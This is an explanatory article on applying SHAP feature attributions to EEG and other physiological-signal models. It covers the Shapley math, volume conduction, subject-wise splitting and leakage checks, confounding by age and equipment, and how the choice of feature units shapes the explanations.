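# Using SHAP to Explain EEG and Other Physiological-Signal Models, and What Feature Importance Can Show

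## Background: physiological-signal models and Shapley values

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining the output of a predictive model. For each prediction, it assigns every input a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the output expected before any inputs are known. Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule for dividing this difference in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share what it earns together. Researchers who train models on recordings of the brain, heart or muscles use SHAP to find out which electrodes, rhythms or heartbeat measures drive the output. Some also treat the highest-ranked inputs as facts about the disease or mental state that the model predicts.

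SHAP is close to standard in this field. Finzel (2025), in *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology*, gathered 85 publications from 2020 to 2024 and counted SHAP 40 times. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that input, came second with 15. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, call SHAP the dominant method in their specialty.

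### The signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers for Neuropsychiatric Diseases* (Huidobro, Meza-Andrade and colleagues, 2025) explains that these electrodes detect the sum of many post-synaptic potentials, the small voltage changes in neurons that receive input from other neurons. Single nerve impulses are too weak to reach the electrodes. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and researchers compute measures of heart-rate variability from the intervals between beats. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles.

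Each electrode, measured against a reference, supplies one channel. EEG laboratories usually place electrodes by the international 10–20 system, in which letters give the region and numbers give the side, so Fp1 is on the left of the forehead and O2 is at the back on the right. *Age-group differences between young and middle-aged adults in spatiotemporal EEG dynamics*, a study from March 2026, recorded 16 scalp electrodes at 200 samples a second and kept 60 clean seconds per participant, which gives 12,000 samples per channel and 192,000 numbers per person.

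Researchers usually cut a recording into epochs, short segments that often last between 2 and 30 seconds, and the model makes one prediction per epoch. *Colored Light Exposure Ensues Chronotype-Based Responses* (2025), for instance, divided five-minute EEG recordings into two-second epochs and drew ten of them at random for analysis. A five-minute recording holds 150 such epochs, so a data set with thousands of epochs may come from a few dozen people.

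The most common way to summarise an epoch is by frequency. EEG activity is a mixture of oscillations, and Huidobro and colleagues list five conventional frequency bands. Delta runs from 0.5 to 4 Hz, theta from 4 to 7 Hz, alpha from 8 to 13 Hz and beta from 13 to 30 Hz, while gamma covers everything above 30 Hz. To get the absolute power in a band, an analyst computes the power spectrum of the signal at one electrode and sums it over the frequencies in that band. Dividing absolute power by the total power over all bands gives relative power, which can fall simply because power in another band has grown.

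The boundaries between EEG frequency bands are conventions, and they vary between papers. *Traumatic Brain Injury Detection Using Electrophysiological Methods*, a 2015 review, quotes a scheme in which delta runs only from 1.5 to 2.5 Hz. *Functional analysis within latent states* (2025) puts alpha at 7–14 Hz and adds that the bands do not correspond to functionally distinct kinds of brain activity. Two papers that both rank "alpha power" first may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

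### Computed features and raw signals

Models of these signals differ in what they take as input. *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* (Martelli, Colella and colleagues, 2026) describes the older, two-stage design. Researchers first compute features such as band power, power ratios or synchrony between channels, then train a conventional classifier on the resulting table. Measuring power in five bands on each of 16 channels gives 80 features, each with a name a neurologist would recognise.

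In the newer design, a deep neural network takes the epoch itself, as an array of channels by time points, instead of the table, and learns its own internal summaries during training. The largest of these networks are foundation models, which developers first train on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG and then adapt to a particular task. *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) reports that such models are increasingly replacing the two-stage design because they predict better and are easier to deploy.

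The difference matters for SHAP because it determines what each attribution describes. On a table of computed features, an attribution applies to a feature such as theta power at Fz, while on raw signals it applies to a single voltage sample. A two-second epoch with 16 channels at 200 samples a second has 6,400 samples, which mean little to a clinician individually. One remedy is to add up the attributions over time so that each channel gets one total, as *A multi-dimensional CNN-Bi-GRU for IoT-based brain–computer interface in early epileptic seizure detection* (2026) does. Shama and colleagues instead convert the sample-by-sample attributions into attributions for frequencies and for locations in the brain.

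Readers cannot tell which design a study used from the type of algorithm alone. *Transparent EEG Analysis*, a 2025 study of dementia, used a recurrent neural network, but its inputs were band powers and entropy measures that the researchers had computed beforehand. The two-stage design may also explain much of SHAP's popularity. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, a 2026 review of deep learning on raw ECG signals, found that only 59 of 121 studies applied any explanation technique. The most common was Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from a network's internal gradients.

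### Volume conduction

Whichever design researchers choose, scalp EEG confronts them with a difficulty that begins in the physics of the head. Brain tissue, fluid, skull and skin all conduct electricity, so the field from any active patch of cortex spreads and reaches many electrodes at once. This is volume conduction. Each channel, as Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016), in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, put it, is a linear mixture of brain and non-brain sources that project to the electrodes in broadly overlapping patterns. (The non-brain sources include the eyes, the scalp muscles and the heart.)

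In symbols, if $z$ lists the activity of the sources at one instant and $x$ lists the voltages at the electrodes, then

$$x = Wz,$$

where the matrix $W$ describes how strongly each source reaches each electrode. A small invented case shows what this does. Take two sources of equal strength that have nothing to do with each other, and let the first electrode record $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ and the second $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$. The sources have a correlation of zero. The two channels have a correlation of 0.96.

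This mixing affects real electrodes even when they are many centimetres apart. The review *Neural synchrony within the motor system* (2012) cites an estimate by Srinivasan and colleagues that it considerably inflates coherence, a measure of how closely two signals keep in step, between electrodes less than 10 cm apart, with a small effect even beyond 20 cm. The mixing also happens without delay, so a raw-signal model receives near-copies of the same activity in the same time sample, and a model of computed features receives band powers that rise and fall together across neighbouring electrodes. The mixing can be undone only approximately, because the sources far outnumber the electrodes and many different patterns of brain activity would therefore produce the same scalp recording.

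When inputs are correlated, such as two electrodes that carry nearly the same information, a model can use either or both and predict about equally well. Shama and colleagues therefore warn that attributions to individual channels can mislead. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem outside EEG, where SHAP can arbitrarily divide credit between predictors that share much of their variance, such as systolic and mean arterial blood pressure. A high rank for electrode T5 is thus weak evidence about the tissue underneath it, and weak evidence even that T5 is more informative than the electrode next to it.

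### Dividing one prediction between two features

Suppose a model estimates the probability that an epoch contains a seizure from two features, A and B. Its output is 0.20 when neither feature is known, 0.50 when only A is known, 0.40 when only B is known, and 0.90 when both are known. Together the features raise the output by 0.70, and we need to decide how much of that increase to attribute to A.

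Feature A's contribution depends on when it is added. Adding A first raises the output from 0.20 to 0.50. Adding it after B raises the output from 0.40 to 0.90, a larger increase, because the two features reinforce each other. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the possible orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
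| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A receives 0.40 and B receives 0.30, which sum to the 0.70 rise.

The general formula does the same for any number of features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let a coalition $S$ be some subset of them that counts as known while the rest count as missing. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output for that coalition. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

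$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out $i$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. There are $d!$ possible orders, and the members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways before $i$ and the remaining features in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. With two features, both weights are one half, which gives the averages in the table. With three, the weight is one third for joining first, one third for joining last, and one sixth for each of the two ways of joining second.

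Exact computation quickly becomes impractical because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit at around 20 features, or about a million coalitions. A modest EEG study with 80 band powers would need more than $10^{24}$ coalitions. Software therefore estimates Shapley values by sampling or by exploiting the structure of particular models.

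### Four properties

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable choice among many. The case for it is that no other rule has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff, here the 0.70 rise.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, receives zero.
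- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two. The attributions for a model that adds the outputs of two smaller models are the sums of the attributions for each.

Shapley himself used three axioms. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom also covers the null player.

The seizure example shows why these properties leave only one answer. The 0.70 rise splits into three pieces, each of which requires a particular group of features. A alone adds 0.30, B alone adds 0.20, and having both adds a further 0.20. In the piece that requires only A, B is a null player and gets nothing, so by efficiency A gets all 0.30. B likewise gets all 0.20 of its own piece. In the joint piece, A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 0.10 each. By additivity, each feature's total is the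 sum of its shares, which is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 for A and 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 for B. Any value function can be split this way, with negative pieces where features overlap, so the same steps determine the answer for every game.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built from the subgames of a single game. A researcher with only one model to explain therefore doesn't need to bring in unrelated games to satisfy additivity.

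The four properties guarantee a fair division of $v$, which in SHAP is the model's output. They hold whether or not the patient really had a seizure, so even a model that is wrong about every epoch has Shapley values that satisfy all four.

### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley values had entered machine learning some years before SHAP had its name. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications by dividing the change from the expected output to the actual one, and who estimated the shares by sampling. For a linear model with independent features the result is very simple. A feature's share is its weight times its distance from the average,

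$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]).$$

If a linear model's weight on alpha power is 0.02 and an epoch has an alpha power of 30 where the average is 20, the Shapley value for alpha power is 0.20. When an epoch's alpha power is exactly average, that value is zero, however large the weight.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, give explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then set out three properties that such explanations should have. Local accuracy requires the numbers and the base value to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a missing feature to receive zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution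 does not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three, so methods of this form that produce other values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee also offered faster ways to estimate Shapley values, including Kernel SHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression and works with any model.

Their theorem guarantees a unique division of credit only after someone has chosen a value function, which defines the model's output when only some inputs are known. A trained model usually needs all its inputs, so running the seizure model with only A known requires filling in B somehow. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different SHAP values for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in the procedure.

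### Local and global explanation

The 0.40 for feature A is a local explanation. It applies to one epoch, and A may lower the output in the next. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases. Wang and colleagues give a clinical example of the difference. An anesthesiologist wants to know why this patient has a high risk score now, while someone auditing the model wants to know which features drive its scores across all patients and whether they make physiological sense.

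SHAP explains individual predictions with local values, which can be aggregated into a global explanation. In the dementia study, the researchers computed SHAP values for 100 EEG segments and combined them into one ranking. The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, because opposite effects would cancel in a plain average. A feature that adds 0.40 to one prediction and subtracts 0.40 from another has a mean of zero but a mean absolute value of 0.40. A ranking by mean absolute value doesn't show the direction of effects, so papers often print a beeswarm plot, with one dot per case, beside it. Finzel found that physiological studies used SHAP mostly for global explanation.

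Global importance, measured by mean absolute SHAP value, reflects how much a feature changes the model's output, whether or not the change improves accuracy. Another method, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's prediction error, so it divides the model's performance among the features. The two measures can differ. If a model has fitted noise in one channel, that channel may have a large mean absolute SHAP value without improving accuracy on new patients.

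### Three questions

*Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs*, published in PLOS One in September 2026, shows why SHAP rankings need careful interpretation. The model sorted EEG epochs containing epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal events that occur between seizures, into five classes that experts had assigned. One version also received features from two ECG electrodes. Those electrodes accounted for 30.9% of the total SHAP attribution, and one of them provided the highest-ranked feature. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifier used the ECG features, but they do not conclude that the heart helps to reveal where in the brain a discharge arises. They list patient identity, the shape of the heartbeat, sleep-wake state and recording conditions among the factors that could explain the result.

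Three questions are in play here, and they need different evidence.

What the model uses is a question about a fixed mathematical function, and SHAP addresses it directly, within the limits of the value function and the estimator.

A feature is associated with an outcome, such as a diagnosis, if the two vary together in some population of people, whether or not the model uses that feature. For example, because of volume conduction, two neighbouring electrodes may indicate a seizure equally well while the model uses only one of them. A feature can also rank high in importance without being associated with the outcome on its own.

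Causal claims are about what would happen to the outcome if something in the body changed. Huidobro and colleagues point out that the normal EEG differs between age groups, so age can confound a comparison. If the patients in a dementia study are older than the controls, a model may well use an EEG measure that only tracks age. That measure would be associated with the diagnosis in those data, but changing it would not affect the disease. Sarpong and Commey observe that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions. Causation may even run the other way. A seizure changes the rhythm at the electrode, and a seizure detector can depend entirely on that rhythm even though the rhythm did not cause the seizure.

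## Checking the model before explaining it

SHAP divides a model's output among its input features whether or not that output is correct. A model that has learned to recognise individual people therefore yields a ranking just as orderly as one that has learned to recognise a disease, and both rankings may describe their models correctly. Before computing any attributions, researchers need other evidence that the model has learned something about the disease.

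A SHAP plot occasionally exposes a faulty model. In the first version of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality, the rule that defined the labels used columns that the model also received as inputs. Those columns and their copies accounted for 99.7% of the total importance. High accuracy had hidden the mistake, but the names of the top-ranked columns revealed it. Faults in EEG models are rarely this easy to spot. No column holds the patient's name, and a model that recognises patients does so through alpha power or heart rate, which are also the features a neurologist would hope to see at the top of the plot.

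### Splitting the data by person

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model during training, which makes the test score too high. In EEG research, it often happens because researchers randomly assign epochs to training and test sets, so almost every participant appears in both. If all of a person's epochs have the same diagnosis label, the model can score well by recognising the person and repeating the label. A subject-wise split prevents this by keeping all of a person's epochs in the same set.

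People are easy to recognise from their EEG. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* found that identity is a major source of variation in band power. The 1/f background, the smooth decline in power with rising frequency beneath peaks such as alpha, carries some of this identity information. When Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) removed this background from the signals in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, the accuracy of identifying people from the models' internal representations fell by 9 to 19 percentage points in two of the three foundation models they tested.

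Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how leakage affects test scores by reusing two published network designs. The first network had to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It reached 99.8% accuracy when two-second segments were split at random, but only 53.0%, indistinguishable from guessing, when whole people were held out. A SHAP analysis of the first result would have ranked electrodes by their importance to a network that could not detect Alzheimer's disease in anyone new.

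The second network was a seizure detector, and its score fell less, from 79.1% to 65.1%. Each of its patients contributed segments with and without seizures, so recognising the patient did not reveal the label. Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 papers that applied deep learning to clinical EEG and found that only 17 had clearly avoided this kind of leakage.

Later work found the same effect in other conditions and signals. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) compared the two kinds of split in children with ADHD and adults with Parkinson's disease. Holding out whole people cut balanced accuracy (the average hit rate across classes) from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, the correlation between predicted and measured pressure was about 0.6 when records were split randomly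 and between 0.29 and 0.37 when they were split by person.

The type of model does not reliably predict how much performance will drop under a subject-wise split, so each model has to be tested. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, used the same 121 children as Aggul and found that a classifier of band powers lost 24.4 points under a subject-wise split, while a convolutional network on raw EEG lost only 2.5. They conclude that such networks generalise better. But Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's model was also a convolutional network on raw EEG, and it lost almost 47 points. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found that one convolutional design lost 4 points on one data set and 28 on another.

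A random split is sometimes appropriate. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) simulated 30 people with 20 epochs each and got 97.0% accuracy with epochs split at random, against 71.0% with each person held out in turn. The higher figure estimates performance on new epochs from people in the training data, which is relevant to a brain–computer interface calibrated to one user. Even then, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends holding out whole blocks or sessions, because neighbouring trials share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact. "Subject-wise" usually refers to splits that hold out whole people, but Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning*, use it for splits within one person's data.

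### Selecting features inside the training folds

A subject-wise split can still leak information if researchers select features before splitting the data. Many EEG studies compute hundreds of features and keep the few that best separate patients from controls. If that selection uses the whole data set, the test subjects' data influence which features are kept. Of 400 features unrelated to the diagnosis, about 20 will pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance, and the selection step will keep them.

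Kinahan and colleagues showed that including test trials in feature selection can inflate accuracy. They used 45 trials from one person who imagined moving the hands or feet, computed 576 features and kept the best 100. Test accuracy was 0.49 when they selected features using only the training trials and 0.60 when they used all trials. When they made the same mistake with a method that finds informative combinations of channels, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.94.

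Leaky feature selection inflates performance most when the signal is weak. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a brain-imaging study, it barely changed the prediction of age, which was already good, but it raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. The inflation also depends on how many features researchers keep. Racz and Csukly found a negligible effect when they kept half of their features, but an average gain of 8.7 percentage points when they kept ten.

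Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021) warned about data leakage from feature selection in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, but the mistake is still common. The systematic review *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found it in every study that selected features. This leakage directly affects SHAP explanations because only selected features can appear in the plot, and a feature selected by chance may well rank high.

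Researchers can avoid this problem during cross-validation, in which they divide the data into parts called folds and test on each fold a model trained on the others. They need to repeat feature selection from scratch each time, using only the training folds. They also need to tune the model's settings using only the training folds, which requires a second round of cross-validation within those folds.

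### Finding the chance level

With two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time on average, but its accuracy in a small study can be far from 50%. Kinahan and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on the same recordings and changed only the random split. Test accuracy ranged from 0.33 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.62.

An empirical chance level shows how well a pipeline does when there is nothing to learn. Researchers shuffle the training labels, refit the whole pipeline, record the test score, and repeat this many times. The real score should be higher than nearly all of the shuffled scores.

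Labels must be shuffled in the same units in which they were assigned. In another experiment, Kinahan and colleagues gave each EEG epoch a random label, and a classifier scored 0.50, which is chance. When they instead gave runs of neighbouring epochs the same random label, accuracy rose to 0.88, because epochs recorded close together resemble each other. A researcher who tested such a block design by shuffling single epochs would estimate chance at 0.50 and wrongly conclude that 0.88 showed a real effect. Shuffling whole blocks avoids this error. When the label is a diagnosis, it should be shuffled between people, so that all of a person's epochs keep the same label.

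Uncertainty should also be judged by the number of people rather than windows. In the Parkinson's cohort, Aggul had 17,056 EEG windows from only 149 people, and the 95% interval for the best model's balanced accuracy was wide, from 0.553 to 0.716.

### Comparing with age or equipment alone

A model can beat chance on new people without having learned to recognize the disease. Lin and colleagues point out that a good score under a subject-wise split may come from a real marker of the condition, from stable personal traits that happen to differ between the groups in that sample, or from both. For example, if patients and controls differ in age, that difference also helps the model classify held-out people.

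A simple test is to train a second model on age alone and evaluate it on the same splits. Researchers can do the same with the recording equipment or the hospital. If the age model scores nearly as well as the full model, the top-ranked SHAP features may be mostly markers of age. Such a result would mean that age could account for much of the full model's score, but it would not prove that the full model relies on age. Comparing groups of similar age, recorded on the same equipment, is more informative where the data allow it.

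### Explaining held-out people

SHAP values should also be computed on data from people who were not in the training set. A flexible model's output on its training data partly reflects details it has memorised, and SHAP will assign importance to the features that carry them. Cross-validation split by person allows everyone to be included in the SHAP analysis, because for each person there is a model trained without their data.

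*Explainable machine learning for Alzheimer's disease characterization using small-sample EEG data* held out one person at a time, selected 12 features using the remaining people's data, and explained the resulting model's prediction for the held-out person. Because the 12 features could change from fold to fold, the paper combined each feature's mean absolute SHAP value with how often it was selected. Absolute alpha power at O2 ranked first by a clear margin.

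Similar SHAP rankings for people in the training data and new people cannot always replace the accuracy comparison. *Disentangling EEG Fingerprinting and Sleep Biomarkers Using Generalized Weighted Ordinal Patterns* found a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two groups for a model of sleep stages, and takes this as strong evidence that the model did not exploit identity. That is plausible for sleep stages, because everyone passes through several each night and identity reveals little about the label. It would be weak evidence for a model that predicts a diagnosis. If that model uses alpha power to recognise people in the training data, it will also use alpha power on new people, so the rankings can match even though its predictions for new people are wrong.

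A plausible ranking does not make up for poor predictions. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman applied SHAP to their convolutional network after the subject-wise test and found the largest contributions at F3, Fz, F4 and Cz, in line with earlier work on ADHD. They avoid causal claims, but the ranking describes a network that labelled 858 of 1,843 epochs from healthy children, nearly half, as ADHD.

### The CAP Sleep Database study

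*Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan, 2026) applies all of these checks to a public collection of overnight recordings from a sleep centre in Parma, Italy. Researchers have reported accuracies of up to 98.9% for classifiers on this database. The study's task was to sort 94 people into five groups using EEG, ECG and chin EMG. It calls all of them patients, although 15 were healthy.

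| Group | People | Median age | Not on the main recording system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 15 | 31 | 9 |
| Insomnia | 9 | 58 | 0 |
| Nocturnal frontal lobe epilepsy | 39 | 29 | 2 |
| Periodic leg movements | 10 | 58 | 0 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder | 21 | 72 | 0 |

The groups differ sharply in age and recording equipment. The oldest healthy control was 42, while the youngest person with REM sleep behaviour disorder (a loss of the normal muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep) was 58. Nine of the 11 recordings made on other systems came from healthy controls.

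Ifat and colleagues rebuilt four published methods: an EEG network by Wadichar and colleagues, decision trees using EEG features by Sharma and colleagues, a network for all three signals by Cheng and colleagues, and an ECG network by Urtnasan and colleagues. They kept the models the same and changed the evaluation one step at a time. First, they gave all four methods the same people and classes, still splitting segments at random. Second, they held out whole patients. Third, they harmonised the recordings by giving them all the same sampling rate, filters and scale. Finally, they averaged each patient's segments into a single diagnosis. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives about 0.20.

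| Method | Random split | Patient-wise split | Plus harmonisation | One decision per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadichar | 0.811 | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.331 |
| Sharma | 0.680 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Cheng | 0.983 | 0.415 | 0.371 | 0.414 |
| Urtnasan | 0.991 | 0.390 | 0.395 | 0.447 |

Nearly all of the loss came with the patient-wise split, which lowered segment-level scores from 0.680–0.991 to 0.177–0.415. To confirm the cause, the researchers restored the random split while keeping the harmonised signals. The Cheng and Urtnasan methods returned to 0.986 and 0.991. The other two recovered fully only on the original signals, so part of their earlier success had depended on properties of the recordings that harmonisation removes. The Wadichar result is the hardest of the four to interpret because the method's class balancing kept segments from only 38 of the 94 patients.

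The rebuilt methods were not exact copies. For example, Sharma and colleagues had not published their filter coefficients, and the substitute may have weakened the rebuilt version. These differences affect comparisons with the published numbers, but each drop in the table is the difference between the same model's results under two splits.

A plain logistic regression gave the best result under patient-wise testing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.572. It made one prediction per patient from summaries of EEG band power, heart-rate variability and muscle tone in each sleep stage. The same pipeline averaged 0.199 with shuffled labels, so the model had clearly learned something. Age alone reached 0.504. Adding age to the signal features left the score at 0.572, perhaps because those features already contained most of the predictive information in age.

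The recording equipment also affected the results. Among the healthy controls, a model could identify the recording system perfectly from the original features, with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Harmonisation lowered the AUC only to 0.852. When the researchers scored only patients from the main system, balanced accuracy fell from 0.572 to 0.530.

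The signals showed some sign of disease beyond age. The insomnia and periodic leg movement groups had the same median age and were recorded with the same equipment. The features separated them with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.582 for age, though this comparison included only 19 people.

### What the SHAP values looked like

The researchers explained each fold's logistic regression on that fold's held-out patients. SHAP values are exact for a linear model, so there was no estimation error. The summed importance, in log-odds, was 2.84 for EEG features and 1.40 for ECG features. However, ECG and heart-rate variability measures were the most common among the top 15 individual features. The EEG total was large partly because there were many more EEG features.

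The fifteen leading features had a median absolute correlation of 0.26 with age, and one measure of heart-rate variability in light sleep reached −0.61. Although 0.26 is modest, a model that combines many such features can still estimate age quite well. Two of the fifteen also differed between recording systems among healthy controls. The feature rankings were only moderately stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.54 between models from different folds.

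Ifat and colleagues printed the age correlations beside the features and marked the two that tracked equipment. Most SHAP figures don't include this information. From the bars alone, a reader would probably have concluded that EEG carries about twice as much information about sleep disorders as ECG, and that altered heart-rate variability during sleep is a leading sign of them. Both conclusions sound reasonable, and researchers have studied heart-rate variability in insomnia and periodic leg movements. But heart-rate variability also changes with age, and the bars would look much the same if the model had mainly separated people in their thirties from people in their seventies. The bars also don't show that age alone scored 0.504.

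### Reporting the checks

Readers can judge a SHAP figure only if the paper describes the checks behind it, and many papers do not. Racz and Csukly screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG. Of these, 22 included too little detail to establish how the researchers had split the data or selected features, and only three gave access to code.

Kinahan and colleagues propose an EEG ML Model Card, a short standard document to accompany a trained model. It extends the general model cards that many developers already publish, which cover topics such as intended use, training data and performance. The EEG version adds sections on the experimental protocol, preprocessing, tuning of settings, and sharing of data and code. Their sample card, for an invented classifier of imagined movements, states that channel selection used only the training data, so a reader can rule out one common leak.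 For the data split, it lists fivefold cross-validation and a separate recording session for evaluation, but does not specify whether the same people took part in both.

Model cards also depend on developers to fill them in candidly. Kinahan and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,000 model cards, which found that developers often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations. Racz and Csukly's checklist, ML-NICAD, has separate entries for data partitioning and feature selection, so an omission there is at least easy to spot.

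## Deciding what counts as a feature

A Shapley value divides a payoff among players, and researchers have to choose what counts as a player in a trained model. A three-second EEG epoch with 16 channels at 128 samples a second holds 6,144 voltage readings. Researchers can treat each reading as a player, or group the readings into 16 channels or six half-second segments. Each choice defines a different game for the same model. Shapley values have their four properties in all of these games, so the properties give no reason to prefer one.

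Even recoding a single feature can change its rank. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained an income classifier's prediction for one person twice, without retraining the classifier. When they entered age as a number, it ranked first, with an attribution of magnitude 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 equal intervals and replaced each person's age with the median age in their interval, and age fell to fifth, at 0.37. An attribution depends partly on how far a value lies from the reference data, and coarser coding can make an unusual age look ordinary. The same could happen to a heart rate of 52 beats a minute if a researcher records it as "below 60".

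### Six kinds of unit

The table uses the three-second epoch above. The counts for segments and blocks depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries.

| Unit | Question it answers | Players | What a missing unit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed measure | Which named property of the epoch moved the output? | 80 (five band powers per channel) | One measure takes another value while the rest keep theirs |
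| Whole channel | Which electrode's signal did the model use? | 16 | Another trace, perhaps a flat one, replaces the whole channel |
| Time segment | Which part of the epoch mattered? | 6 (half a second each, all channels together) | Other values replace a stretch of signal |
| Time–frequency block | Which rhythm mattered, where and when? | 192 (four bands and three one-second windows per channel) | One rhythm disappears from one channel for one second |
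| Raw sample | Which voltage readings mattered? | 6,144 | One reading jumps to another value |
| Internal dimension | Which outputs of a pretrained model did the classifier use? | 512 | One number changes, perhaps to a combination that no EEG would produce |

Computing exact Shapley values takes 64 model runs per epoch when the features are six segments and 65,536 when they are 16 channels. For the other four units, the values have to be estimated, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

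The last column matters because any part removed from a continuous signal has to be replaced with something, and the model reacts to the replacement too. A flat EEG trace looks like a disconnected electrode. An ECG with one heartbeat removed looks like a pause in the heart's rhythm, which is a clinical finding, so a model trained on arrhythmias may respond to the pause. Computed measures have a similar problem. Relative powers in five bands add up to 1, but replacing only the alpha value with one from another epoch usually changes the total, which gives the model a spectrum that no recording could have.

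Removing a channel also leaves much of the activity it recorded in the data, because volume conduction spreads that activity to nearby electrodes. A small attribution for C3 can therefore mean that the model could get the same activity from the electrodes around it.

### Raw samples in a motor imagery study

Some brain–computer interfaces work by motor imagery, in which the user imagines a movement without making it. Pérez-Velasco, Marcos-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling motor imagery brain patterns using explainable artificial intelligence*, studied EEGSym, a convolutional network that distinguishes imagined left-hand movements from right-hand ones. They used two public data sets that together cover 171 people. For each person, they explained a model that was not trained on that person's trials. Accuracy on new people averaged 88.6% in one data set and 90.2% in the other.

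Each of the 6,144 readings in the input, the 16-channel, three-second epoch described above, received an attribution. The estimator, GradientExplainer, moves from an all-zero signal to the real epoch in small steps rather than deleting readings one at a time. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to each reading, and it adds up these responses. A "missing" reading here is one whose amplitude is zero.

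The researchers averaged the attributions over correctly classified trials, which gave a map of channels against time. The strongest contributions came between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the cue. To rank channels, they summed the absolute attributions in each channel and divided by the total for all channels.

| Electrode pair | Position on the scalp | Share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
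| F7 and F8 | Frontal, towards the temples | 34.3% |
| C3 and C4 | Central, left and right | 18.1% |
| T7 and T8 | Temporal, above the ears | 10.8% |
| P3 and P4 | Parietal, nearer the midline | 9.4% |
| O1 and O2 | Occipital, back of the head | 8.9% |
| Cz and Pz | On the midline | 8.7% |
| F3 and F4 | Frontal, nearer the midline | 5.3% |
| P7 and P8 | Parietal, towards the sides | 4.5% |

C3 and C4 lie over the areas that control hand movement, so the top ranking of F7 and F8 is surprising. Pérez-Velasco and colleagues attribute this ranking to planning in the prefrontal cortex. But F7 and F8 are also close to the eyes, and the researchers list no preprocessing step for removing eye movements. A glance toward the imagined hand could produce a similar map.

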